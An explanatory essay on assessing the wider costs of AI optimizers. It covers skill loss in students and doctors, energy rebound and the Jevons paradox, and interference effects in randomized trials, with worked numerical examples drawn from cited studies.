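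Whether the debt is worth taking on depends on how long people will keep the program. Suppose AI saves 40 hours of work on a feature, but the untidy code adds two hours of maintenance a month. The extra maintenance cancels the saving after 20 months. If the program is a prototype that the firm throws away after three months, the firm still saves 34 hours. If it is a billing system that runs for ten years, the firm loses 200 hours.

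### Skills that people lose or never learn

A student who gets help from AI can finish today's exercise but know less next month. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in the autumn of 2023 at a large high school in Turkey and reported the study in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a second used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third used only textbooks and other traditional materials.

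The broadcaster KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results as percentages of what the group without AI achieved. Suppose a student in that group solved 10 practice problems and then scored 50 on the test, which everyone took without AI.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 14.8 | 41.5 |
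| Chatbot that gave hints | 22.7 | 50 |

The groups were randomized, so the chatbots probably caused the differences. Students with the ordinary chatbot had a net loss of learning, because the answers to practice problems have no use in themselves. The hints version did no harm, but its very high practice scores brought no gain on the test. A school that chose software by practice scores would have rated both chatbots above the textbook.

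An unaided test may be the wrong functional unit if these students will have AI at hand for the rest of their lives. In that case the school should test them with AI, and the ordinary chatbot might do better. But people also need to notice when the AI is wrong, and according to PsyPost, students who never practise may not develop that skill. Before the trial, a school could decide whether it cares more about how students work with AI or without it and test that, or test both.

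A later working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), points in the same direction as the Turkish trial, according to FutureEd, an education think tank.

Teachers who save time with AI can also leave their students worse off. FutureEd also reports on a draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in the spring of 2025. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, thinks that teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results aren't good enough. If Sungu is right, the teachers save preparation time but their students get worse lessons, and a record of the teachers' hours would show only the time saved.

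Experienced people may lose skills as well. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer afterwards. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

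Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had started using such a system performed without it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises their results from four centres in Poland. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

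For now this is only a correlation, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients, the season or some wider trend may have changed. For example, if the doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the rate without AI would have fallen even if nobody's skill had changed. The review found no other direct evidence on the question.

Even if the loss is real, it has to be set against the gain when the AI is on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without, a gain of 12.5 points. The two countries' patients differed too much for a direct comparison, but the changes can serve as an illustration. If a hospital examines a share *u* of its patients without AI, its overall detection rate changes by

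12.5 × (1 − *u*) − 6.0 × *u*

percentage points. The result is positive as long as *u* is below about 68%. A hospital that uses AI for half its patients would gain about 3 points overall, and one that uses it for a fifth would lose about 2. With the smallest plausible loss of skill, the limit rises to 89%, and with the largest it falls to 54%.

The size of the gain is also disputed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a report on a Norwegian trial, notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefits seen in randomized trials. If AI added only 3 points, the hospital would have to use it for more than two thirds of its patients to benefit overall.

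The overall rate also doesn't show who bears the loss. A patient examined when the system is broken gets a doctor who may be out of practice, and gains nothing from the adenomas the AI found in other people. The hospital could reduce that loss by having every doctor work without AI one day a week, but it would give up some of the gain on those days. The detection rates on those days would at least show early whether skills were slipping.

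### Costs worth moving

Moving a cost to someone else is worthwhile if they can bear it more cheaply. A supervisor who sets the depot's charging times by hand costs $25 a night. With the scheduler, a clerk spends $5 worth of time on route changes instead. After the fee and the difference in electricity, the depot is $14 a night better off. The clerk has more to do, but the depot can pay for that time, or take another task away, and still be better off. Moving a cost is harder to justify when nobody compensates the person who takes it on. For example, arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and the authors who saved time by using AI pay them nothing.

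Postponing work can also reduce it. A firm may sensibly leave untidy code alone until next year if it expects better tools to clean it up in a fraction of the time. The firm should write down that forecast and check it later. Waiting is unlikely to save work if other programs will soon depend on the code, since each of them makes the code harder to change.

Payments should be counted differently from work. Suppose an AI system writes fuller visit notes than a clinic's doctor used to, and the clinic then bills the insurer $10 more per visit. If the treatment is the same, the clinic gains $10 and the insurer loses $10. An assessor working for the insurer should count the full $10 as a loss, while an assessor working for society should leave it out but count the cost of running the system and any extra time spent disputing bills. If the fuller notes help the next doctor avoid a dangerous prescription,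 the patient also benefits, but neither the clinic's accounts nor the insurer's would show it.

Benefits like that are as easy to miss as costs, so evaluators should also look for what each person does less of, or can now do for the first time. In the Copilot study, the least active contributors sent in more code. For a maintainer, that may mostly mean a longer review queue. But some newcomers become maintainers themselves, which gives the project more people to share the reviews. The study covered only the first year after the preview, which is probably too short to see this benefit.

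## Estimate how much extra use the saving causes

Most of the calculations so far held the amount of activity fixed. The bus depot charged the same 40 buses every night, whatever it paid for electricity. In practice, extra use, or rebound, offsets part of the expected saving. If the extra use exceeds the expected saving, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

### Two quantities called rebound

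Suppose a delivery firm's AI route planner cuts the fuel needed per delivery by a fraction *n*, and deliveries then grow by a fraction *e* because they have become cheaper. As shares of the fuel the firm burned before:

- total fuel use is now (1 − *n*)(1 + *e*)
- the expected saving was *n*
- the extra deliveries burn *e*(1 − *n*)

The rebound effect, *R*, is the share of the expected saving that the extra deliveries take back:

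*R* = *e*(1 − *n*) / *n*

Total fuel use rises when *R* is above 100%, which happens when *e* is greater than *n*/(1 − *n*). The table shows the results for a planner that cuts fuel per delivery by 20%.

| Growth in deliveries (*e*) | Change in total fuel use | Share of the saving lost (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20% | 0% |
| 10% | −12% | 40% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | +12% | 160% |

People use "rebound" for both *e* and *R*, and confusing them leads to large errors. A manager who sees deliveries grow by 10% and calls this a 10% rebound would expect the firm to keep nine tenths of the saving, or 18%, but it keeps only 12%.

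The larger the saving per use, the more use has to grow to cancel it. Use has to grow by 5.3% to cancel a 5% saving, and by 100% to cancel a 50% saving. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. If the average fell as much, total energy use rose only if people sent more than 33 times as many prompts.

### Which costs fall

How much more computing people use depends on how far its full price falls, and energy may be a small part of that price. A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons' Paradox* estimates that power makes up about 10% of the cost of AI computing, based on figures for training. DeepMind's cooling controller would save 1.6% of a building's energy at an average Google site, which at that share would make computing about 0.16% cheaper. To cancel the saving, computing would have to grow by 1.6%, or about 10% for every 1% fall in price. Few products have demand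 that sensitive to price, so most of the energy saving probably remained.

A program that gives the same answers in half the chip time halves the cost of chips as well as power for each answer. If demand doubles when the price halves, total energy use returns to its original level.

An optimizer that saves labour can raise energy use even more easily. Suppose the route planner saves only 5% of the fuel per delivery, but saves enough of the drivers' time that the firm cuts its prices by 15%. If deliveries then grow by 15%, fuel use rises by 9% and *R* is 285%. Anyone measuring the planner's effect on fuel use should count the deliveries that cheaper labour made possible, although an economist studying fuel efficiency alone would leave them out.

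Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, similarly distinguish a gain in efficiency alone from one that comes with other changes to the product. They cite a programme in Mexico that subsidised efficient appliances. Households that replaced a refrigerator cut their electricity use by only 7%, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before. The new appliances may have been larger or quieter, and the subsidy left households with more money to spend.

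Other costs can also hold demand back. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) predicts that cheaper AI evaluation of work will raise an organisation's total use of it only if the organisation has a large unmet need for evaluation and other costs don't dominate. If an AI check costs 10 cents and somebody spends $5 worth of time reading the result, halving the AI's price cuts the total cost of each check by only about 1%.

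### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The growth in the firm's own deliveries is direct rebound, the extra use of the thing that became more efficient. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from two wider responses. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else, as a customer who pays less for deliveries might put the money towards a flight. Macroeconomic rebound comes from changes in prices and incomes across the economy. If many firms burn less diesel, its price falls and other people burn more. Economy-wide rebound is the net result of all three.

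Jevons was concerned with the whole economy. He argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would make coal power worthwhile in more industries. Around 1980 the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes separately revived the idea that efficiency could raise energy use. Harry Saunders named it the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate in 1992 and showed that a standard model of economic growth could produce backfire. Gillingham and colleagues object that Saunders's result follows from the model's assumptions, because the model treats energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods. A model in which production needs energy and other inputs in fixed proportions would show no rebound.

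The fall in energy prices can't cause backfire by itself. Suppose that when the price of oil falls by 1%, buyers want *d*% more and producers supply *s*% less. The lower price then offsets roughly *d*/(*d* + *s*) of any saving. This share is 29% if *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 1.0, and 75% if *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2. It stays below 100% as long as producers supply less when the price falls. Gillingham and colleagues think 20–30% is likely for oil, because producers can adjust a great deal over the long run.

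Backfire therefore needs other causes, such as a shift of investment into energy-intensive industries or an invention that spreads from one industry to others. Gillingham and colleagues expect this shift in investment to have a small effect, because energy is usually used alongside labour and machines and can't easily replace them. They find very little evidence on the spread of inventions.

### Estimates at each boundary

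Researchers usually estimate direct rebound from how people respond to fuel prices. If people drive 2% more when fuel costs 10% less, the direct rebound from a more efficient car should be about 20%. This assumes that drivers respond to better mileage as they do to cheaper fuel, and the evidence on that is mixed. Most of the studies that Gillingham and colleagues trust cover short or medium periods. Over longer periods people can move house or change jobs, so the response is probably larger.

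| What the estimate includes | Rebound |
|---|---|
| Extra driving or household electricity use | 5–40%, mostly 5–25% |
| The above, plus other things that households buy | Mostly 20–40% |
| A whole economy, in 21 equilibrium models | 58% on average; alternative assumptions give about 12% to over 200% |
| A whole economy, in 12 studies using other methods | 71% on average; main results run from −36% to 208% |

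The first two rows come from Gillingham and colleagues and the last two from Brockway and colleagues. An equilibrium model is a set of equations for how producers and consumers respond to prices. Researchers run it with and without an efficiency gain and compare total energy use. The other 12 studies include statistical analyses of historical data and simpler models of economic growth.

The estimates get larger and much less certain as the boundary widens. In two similar models, the rebound from more efficient industry was about 30% for the UK and over 130% for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to trade, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales. In the UK model, the rebound for electricity was 21% if the supply of workers was fixed and 47% if it could grow. In one statistical study of 40 countries, the average rebound was 150%, but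 results for individual countries ran from −2,716% to +636%, a range Brockway and colleagues call implausible.

Widening the boundary can lower the estimate as well as raise it. When researchers modelled an efficiency gain in German industry, the worldwide rebound was smaller than the rebound within Germany. German firms exported more, so their competitors abroad produced less and used less energy.

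The result also depends on what the assessor measures. In one Scandinavian model, making homes more efficient caused a rebound of about 40% for energy but over 100% for carbon. The homes saved very clean electricity, and some of the activity that replaced this use ran on dirtier energy.

Brockway and colleagues conclude that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of expected savings, and they find it striking that such different methods broadly agree. Jenkins, Nordhaus and Shellenberger (2011) argue in *Energy Emergence* that rebound could sometimes cancel the whole saving, because many small responses combine at the global scale. Gillingham and colleagues are not persuaded by the evidence for backfire, where rebound exceeds the saving, because models can produce almost any result depending on their assumptions and nobody can observe the same world without the efficiency gain. Borenstein,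 an energy economist at Berkeley, calculates that backfire is unlikely for cars and lighting, though rebound still significantly reduces their savings. Those calculations leave out economy-wide effects.

The two sides are closer on the likely size of rebound than their argument over backfire suggests. Gillingham and colleagues' rough guesses add up to 60%, a total they expect most cases not to exceed. The average of the equilibrium models is almost the same, but most of those models treat efficiency gains as free. A firm that pays for its optimizer has less of the saving left to spend, so its indirect rebound should be smaller. An assessor with no better information about a pure energy saving can reasonably start by assuming that the wider economy takes back half of it, and should then check whether the verdict changes at 20% and at 100%.

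### Growth that would have happened anyway

Only the extra use that the efficiency gain causes counts as rebound. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's data centres did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by 84%. The rebound depends on how much of the growth in computing would have happened without that improvement.

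| Share of the growth that efficiency caused | Rebound (*R*) |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Half | 14% |
| All | 107% |

In the middle row, computing would have grown to 3.75 times its 2010 level anyway, and efficiency raised it by a further 73%, to 6.5 times. Two assessors who agree on every meter reading could therefore disagree on whether efficiency saved a lot of energy or slightly increased its use. The last row is hard to believe, since it implies people would have wanted no more computing in 2018 than in 2010 if computers hadn't improved. But efficiency could plausibly have caused a large share of the growth, because services such as streaming video might have been too expensive on 2010 hardware.

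Wiesner and colleagues think efficiency kept energy use steady in those years because people could only watch so many videos or run so many searches. They argue that AI models that reason step by step have no such limit because more computing keeps improving their answers, so developers will put any efficiency gain into longer reasoning or larger deployments. That is a good reason to expect a higher rebound than in the past, but estimating its size would also require knowing how many customers think a better answer is worth its price, which Wiesner and colleagues don't measure.

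Luccioni and colleagues describe several forms that rebound from AI could take. For direct rebound, they cite the chip designer Nvidia, which shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips were becoming more efficient. For indirect rebound, their example is new AI features that run only on the latest phones, which encourages people to replace phones that still work. They also describe time rebound. A robot vacuum cleaner saves its owner an hour, and the effect on emissions depends on whether the owner spends it reading or driving to the shops.

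These examples help an assessor decide where to look, but Luccioni and colleagues don't estimate *e* or *R* for any of them, or how many chips Nvidia would have sold without the efficiency gains. Some of the growth came from models becoming more capable, and companies might have bought even more chips if each had done less work. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) have the same problem in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where they note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite efficiency gains. The gains were not enough to stop the growth, but this doesn't show that they caused it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) is more careful, and says only that falling AI prices and rising use are "consistent with" a Jevons-like rebound.

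Widening the boundary to the whole world makes cause and effect even harder to separate. In *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026) find that resource efficiency and total resource use have historically risen together. They report that the world now consumes more of every material than it used to, except for sheep's wool, asbestos and mercury. They call this an observation, not a law, and note that population and incomes also grew at an unprecedented rate in the twentieth century. Richer people would have used more resources even if efficiency had not improved.

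A firm can separate the two kinds of growth much better than a country can. Suppose a company gives its route planner to 20 of its 40 depots, chosen at random, and fuel per delivery falls by 20% there. Over the next year, deliveries grow by 15% at those depots and 5% at the rest. The planner raised deliveries by 1.15/1.05 − 1, or 9.5%, so *R* is 38%. An assessor who used the full 15% would have got 60%. But if depots with the planner took customers from those without it, 38% is too high, because some of the extra deliveries moved from one depot to another. The company can check this by giving the planner to whole regions whose depots don't compete with depots elsewhere.

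### Energy saved or added outside data centres

Most discussion of AI and the Jevons paradox concerns the energy that AI itself uses. Masley argues that this boundary is too narrow. Factories now use far more energy making solar panels than they did in 1980, because panels became cheap and people bought more of them. But each panel prevents much more carbon than its manufacture emits, so the growth was good for the climate. Masley thinks growth in AI's energy use would also be good for the climate if AI prevented more emissions elsewhere than it caused. He cites an International Energy Agency estimate that existing uses of AI, if widely adopted, could cut energy-related CO2 by about 5% in 2035, though the agency also warned that rebound could undercut this reduction. The reader who commented on power costs objects that most of the growth in energy use comes from generative AI, while most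 of the savings come from other kinds of AI.

Researchers rarely study these wider effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Only 11% addressed systemic effects such as rebound. Of those, 53% were positive about AI, compared with 92% of the studies of particular applications. Part of that gap may exist because many of the applications studied were built to save energy.

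In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that studied Cursor, tried to estimate the wider effects in the United States. They took estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could speed up, averaged these over the workers in each sector, and multiplied the result by the sector's energy use. For industry, this gave 24% of 18.9 quadrillion BTU (Q), or about 4.5 Q. One Q is about 293 terawatt-hours. Across all three sectors, AI could affect the use of 12.1 Q.

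This step assumes that a sector's energy use is spread across its workers in proportion to their tasks. The figure is rough, because 24% of the staff's work doesn't account for 24% of the gas a furnace burns. A second method, which gave more weight to people who operate equipment, put the exposed energy at 8.8 Q but led to almost the same final result.

He and colleagues then calculated the net change in each sector:

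Δ*E* = *αE*[(1 − *n*)(1 + *e*) − 1] + *E*<sub>new</sub>

Here *E* is the exposed energy and *α* is the share of it for which people have adopted AI. The term in brackets is calculated the same way as for the delivery firm. The main results leave out *E*<sub>new</sub>, the energy for activities that didn't exist before AI. He and his colleagues set *α* to 1 (full adoption) and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from ranges in earlier research.

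| Sector | Median change in energy use | 90% of runs fell between |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −0.22 Q | −0.50 and +0.08 Q |
| Industry | +1.25 Q | +0.49 and +2.19 Q |
| Commercial and freight transport | +1.12 Q | +0.40 and +2.02 Q |
| Total | +2.16 Q | +0.52 and +4.12 Q |

The total is more than three times the 0.6 Q of electricity that US data centres used in 2023. Commercial buildings save energy in the model because cheaper cooling doesn't make firms want much more office space. The efficiency gains in these buildings are also small, because an office stays heated and lit even when the people in it finish their work sooner.

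The signs in the table depend heavily on how strongly customers are assumed to respond to lower costs. For each sector, He and colleagues multiplied a basic growth in activity by a number representing this response, about 0.5 for commercial buildings and about 2 for industry and transport. With their central values for industry, *n* is 18% and *e* is 51%, so energy use rises by 24%. If the multiplier were 1, energy use would rise by 3%, and at 0.5 it would fall by 8%. Industry and transport used more energy in over 99% of the runs, mainly because every multiplier in the range assumed for them was high enough to produce an increase. He and colleagues say that these percentages are not probabilities.

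Nobody has yet measured AI's rebound in these sectors, so the ranges come from other technologies. For transport, they are based on research into ride-hailing, private driving and self-driving cars. The model applies these ranges to lorries, trains, ships and planes, whose customers may respond quite differently.

The study also illustrates the difference between *e* and *R*. One source for its activity growth is a 55% rebound in manufacturing, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the rebound literature usually reports *R*. When they converted such figures into *e*, the total fell to +1.08 Q, and the sign stayed the same in every sector. That result still implies an *R* above 100% in industry and transport, because their energy use rises. Brockway and colleagues found an average rebound of 65% for efficiency gains by producers. If *R* were 65% in all three sectors, the model's central efficiency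 gains would cut energy use by about 0.8 Q.

He and colleagues have a possible defence, because those earlier studies mostly modelled gains in energy efficiency alone. If AI also saves a lot of labour, it could lower prices and raise output much more, as in the example of the route planner that saved drivers' time. The model doesn't calculate that fall in prices, so it can't show whether AI would raise output enough.

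The assumption of full adoption matters too. He and colleagues estimate +0.54 Q if every sector reaches a quarter of full adoption, but offices are adopting AI much faster than factories or road freight. The study uses data on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work to estimate how much energy is currently exposed to AI: 1.14 Q in commercial buildings, 0.19 Q in industry and 0.06 Q in transport. Multiplying these by the study's median change per unit of exposed energy gives a total of only +0.01 Q. Even with its high rebound assumptions, the model implies that AI's effect outside data centres is close to zero today. The forecast increase depends on factories and freight firms adopting AI on a large scale.

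### When extra use is worth having

People who use more of something because it got cheaper usually benefit from the extra use. Gillingham and colleagues therefore argue that this rebound is normally a benefit of an efficiency policy, unless it seriously harms others. They think policies designed to prevent rebound are likely to do more harm than good.

Suppose a household pays 20 cents per kWh, and an AI thermostat cuts the electricity for an hour of cooling from 1 kWh to 0.8 kWh. An hour now costs 16 cents instead of 20, so the household runs its air conditioner for 110 hours a month instead of 100. Each of the extra ten hours is worth at least 16 cents to the household, but less than 20. If their average value is 18 cents, the household gains 20 cents in total from the extra hours, on top of the $4 it saves on the first 100.

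The extra hours of cooling use 8 kWh and give the household a 20-cent gain, so they do more harm than good if each kWh does more than 2.5 cents of damage to other people. If the power station emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh and each tonne does $100 of damage, the harm is 4 cents per kWh, or 32 cents for the extra cooling. But total electricity use still falls by 12 kWh, so the thermostat leaves both the household and everyone else better off overall.

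Even backfire can leave people better off. If the household ran the air conditioner for 150 hours, it would use 120 kWh, or 20% more than before. By the same reasoning it would gain about $5, while the extra 20 kWh would cause 80 cents of damage. Ignoring the price of the thermostat, society would lose overall only if the damage were above 25 cents per kWh. But a city that had promised to cut its electricity use would still miss its target.

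Wiesner and colleagues recommend two policies that deal with the harm directly. A tax equal to the damage would raise the price to 24 cents per kWh, so the household would run the air conditioner only when cooling was worth its full cost. A cap on total electricity use would guarantee the target no matter how strongly people respond to lower costs. Under a binding cap, extra cooling in one home would leave less electricity for somebody else, so the assessor would need to find out who got less.

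The argument that extra use is a benefit is weaker when people don't freely choose it or can't judge its value. Luccioni and colleagues include AI-targeted advertising among their examples of indirect effects, because it leads people to buy more. If an advert persuades someone to buy a jacket they never wear, the purchase is poor evidence of a benefit.

Some of the harm from extra use may also be unrelated to energy. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, considers the objection that such a tax would suppress useful demand. It proposes applying the tax only once AI brings transformative economic growth, and claims that unemployment and inequality would outweigh the benefit of lower prices. If that is right, even AI that ran on free, clean power could have a harmful rebound, which a carbon tax wouldn't correct and an assessor who counted only energy would miss.

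## Test for effects on people who do not use the optimizer

A delivery firm that gives its route planner to half its depots may find that those depots took some of their extra deliveries from the other half. Statisticians call it interference when what one person receives changes the outcome for another. An ordinary randomized trial assumes there is none. That assumption was reasonable in METR's trial of AI coding tools, because fixing one bug faster seldom changes how long another takes. It fails when people compete for the same jobs, customers or readers.

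### A 20-point gain and no extra jobs

Suppose 200 equally qualified applicants compete for 100 jobs, so each has a 50% chance. A researcher randomly gives half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Their success rate rises to 60%, and the others' rate falls to 40% because there are still only 100 jobs. The researcher compares the two rates and reports a gain of 20 points, but employers would have hired 100 people without the tool too.

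The group without AI was meant to serve as the baseline, but the tool changed that group's results too. The 20-point difference arose because users gained 10 points and everyone else lost 10. The randomization was sound, and a bigger trial would only estimate the same difference more precisely.

The result also depends on how many applicants have the tool. The table assumes that an applicant with AI is always one and a half times as likely to get a job as one without.

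| Share with AI | Success with AI | Success without AI | Gain a trial would report | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 50% | | 100 |
| 25% | 67% | 44% | 22 points | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 75% | 55% | 36% | 18 points | 100 |
| 100% | 50% | | | 100 |

In every row, the success rate is higher with the tool, so an applicant is better off using it. But a government deciding whether to buy it for everyone needs to compare the top row with the bottom one, and that comparison shows no extra jobs. Researchers cannot make this comparison with a trial inside a single market.

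### Randomize whole markets

Researchers can assign whole towns, or whole groups of competing sellers, to have the tool or go without. If the groups don't affect one another, the difference in outcomes between those with the tool and those without is the effect of everyone having it. This design doesn't show how much users gain at other people's expense, because everyone in the groups with the tool uses it.

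It also needs far more people. Applicants in one town share a local economy, so their results tend to rise and fall together. With *m* people in each town and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the effective sample size is the total number of people divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *m* is 200 and *ρ* is 0.05, then 40,000 applicants in 200 towns give about as much information as 3,650 applicants whose results are uncorrelated.

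*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with an ordinary trial on Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged guests a higher booking fee than usual on some of 2.6 million listings and a lower one on the others. The researchers first sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomized the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster had the same fee.

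When the team randomized individual listings, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When it randomized clusters, the estimated reduction was 0.277. About 20% of the first estimate, give or take 9 percentage points, was therefore due to interference. Guests who saw both fees side by side probably moved to the cheaper listing, and the trial counted each move twice, as a booking lost by one group and gained by the other. Guests could not make that move if Airbnb raised the fee everywhere.

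These are measured results, and the 20% is a minimum because some guests still compared listings from different clusters. Holtz and colleagues expected more interference where guests were scarce, because almost every room gets booked where guests are plentiful. They estimated 29% where guests were scarce and 12% where guests were plentiful, but the difference could be due to chance.

The loss of precision was large even at this scale. The cluster trial had about three times as many listings as the individual trial (1.96 million versus 0.65 million), but their margins of error were almost the same.

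Clustering fails when competitors end up in different groups. Holtz and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, clustering never increases the bias, but their proof covers only changes that push demand in the same direction for every seller. An AI pricing tool raises some prices and lowers others, so a firm testing one can't rely on that guarantee.

### Vary the share of people who get it

In a two-stage design, researchers first assign each market a share at random, such as 25% or 75%, and then give the tool to that share of the people in it. They then compare people without the tool across markets with different shares to measure how other people's use affects them. The drawback is that each comparison rests on fewer markets, because the researchers have to spread them over several shares.

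*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study job-search help in France. From 2007, private agencies offered graduates under 30 who had been out of work for months a personal adviser and regular meetings. The researchers randomly divided 235 local labour markets into five groups, where agencies offered help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those eligible. The table gives the results for the 11,806 survey respondents who had not reported having a job at the start.

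| Comparison after eight months | Difference in the share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| People offered help and people not offered it, in areas with the programme | +2.5 points |
| People not offered help in areas with the programme, and people in areas without it | −2.1 points |
| People offered help, and people in areas without the programme | +0.3 points |

An ordinary trial would have reported only the 2.5-point advantage. Nearly all of that gap came from losses among people who were not offered help, and the remaining 0.3 points could easily be chance. After a year, the advantage had disappeared.

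Only 43% of these job seekers took up the offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 found a stable job because of the programme. In the same areas there were about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on a job. The loss per person was smaller than the gain, but it affected more than twice as many people. The comparisons in the table are measured, but the estimate of 36 also depends on the assumption that displacement would have hurt participants and non-participants equally. Neither figure is precise, and the programme's true net effect on jobs could be zero or somewhat positive.

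The evidence of displacement is moderately strong. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it is clear for men but not for women, which Crépon and colleagues couldn't explain. But the loss was largest where jobs were scarcest, as we would expect if competition for jobs caused it. In areas of high unemployment during the 2008 recession, people not offered help were 7.7 points less likely to find a stable job, compared with 0.9 points elsewhere.

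The study could not show that displacement grew with the share of people offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% changed the situation of fewer than 10% of a typical applicant's young competitors. A trial of an AI tool would have the same problem if most competitors were outside the study, and a worse one if people in the 0% towns could download a similar tool.

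A firm may not need a new experiment to look for effects on non-users. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that researchers can estimate them without randomizing in two stages, as long as every possible assignment had some chance of occurring. If a firm tossed a coin to decide whether each worker in hundreds of four-person teams got the optimizer, some teams would have one user and others three. The firm could then compare non-users in the two kinds of team.

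### Switch the whole system on and off

Some optimizers run a single system that researchers can't divide into separate markets. Suppose an AI dispatcher assigns couriers to food orders across a city. If it handles only half the orders, it may take the nearest couriers and make the other half late. The firm can instead switch the AI on and off for the whole city in randomly chosen hours. This switchback design estimates the effect on all customers, including those who would have lost couriers to the AI if it had handled only half the orders.

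*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that estimates from switchback experiments vary a lot because their precision depends on the number of assignments. Two weeks of hourly switching gives 336 assignments, even if the firm delivers a million meals in that time.

The other difficulty is carryover. When the AI switches off, the couriers are still where it sent them, so the next hour doesn't show how the system performs without it. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyse systems in which the effects of the past fade at a steady rate. With carryover, the error of a standard switchback trial of length *T* shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/3</sup>, compared with the *T*<sup>−1/2</sup> that could be achieved without it. Halving the error therefore requires a trial eight times as long, rather than four. Ignoring the data from the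 start of each period, while the system settles, recovers most of this loss.

Switching doesn't work when effects last longer than any practical switching period. Somebody who gets a job on Monday with an AI-written application still has it on Tuesday, when the tool is off. Holtz and colleagues considered the design a poor fit for Airbnb, where guests often browse for days or weeks before booking. Switching would also miss slow changes, such as customers ordering more often once they learn to trust the delivery times.

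### Ask people to value a world without it

Bookings and jobs leave records, but companies don't record some other losses, such as when someone is left out because they don't use an app their friends use. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) included such losses when they estimated the value of TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

Economists usually value a product by how much its users would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. For a social platform, part of that payment compensates for being left out, a harm that exists only because other people use the platform. Suppose a student would need $40 to quit a platform while everyone else stayed, but would pay $10 to have everyone at the college quit together. The standard method values the platform at $40 for that student, even though the student would prefer that it didn't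 exist.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students, using incentives to encourage honest answers. Both platforms made the students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the measure included losses to non-users. The experiments measured the students' valuations, but the conclusion that the platforms made them worse off assumes that students can judge life without a platform they have grown used to. The conclusion also applies to each platform as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the AI that ranks the posts helps or harms.

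The job applicants could be in the same trap. If everyone else has the AI tool, an applicant without it has a 33% chance of a job and an applicant with it has 50%. If a job is worth $3,000 more to them than staying unemployed, each would pay up to $500 for the tool. At a price of $50, all 200 would buy it, and together they would be $10,000 worse off than if nobody had bought it. The tool would still look like a great success in a survey that measured only what it was worth to each user.

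### Job applications written with AI

Real applicants differ in ability, so AI can also change who gets hired. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short proposal and a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and workers who did so were more likely to do the job well. Employers could therefore use proposals to judge workers they had never met. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, then compared employers' choices before and after AI writing tools became common.

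| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| A proposal scoring one standard deviation higher was worth as much to employers as a $25.67 lower price before, and $14.85 after | Statistical estimate from actual hiring |
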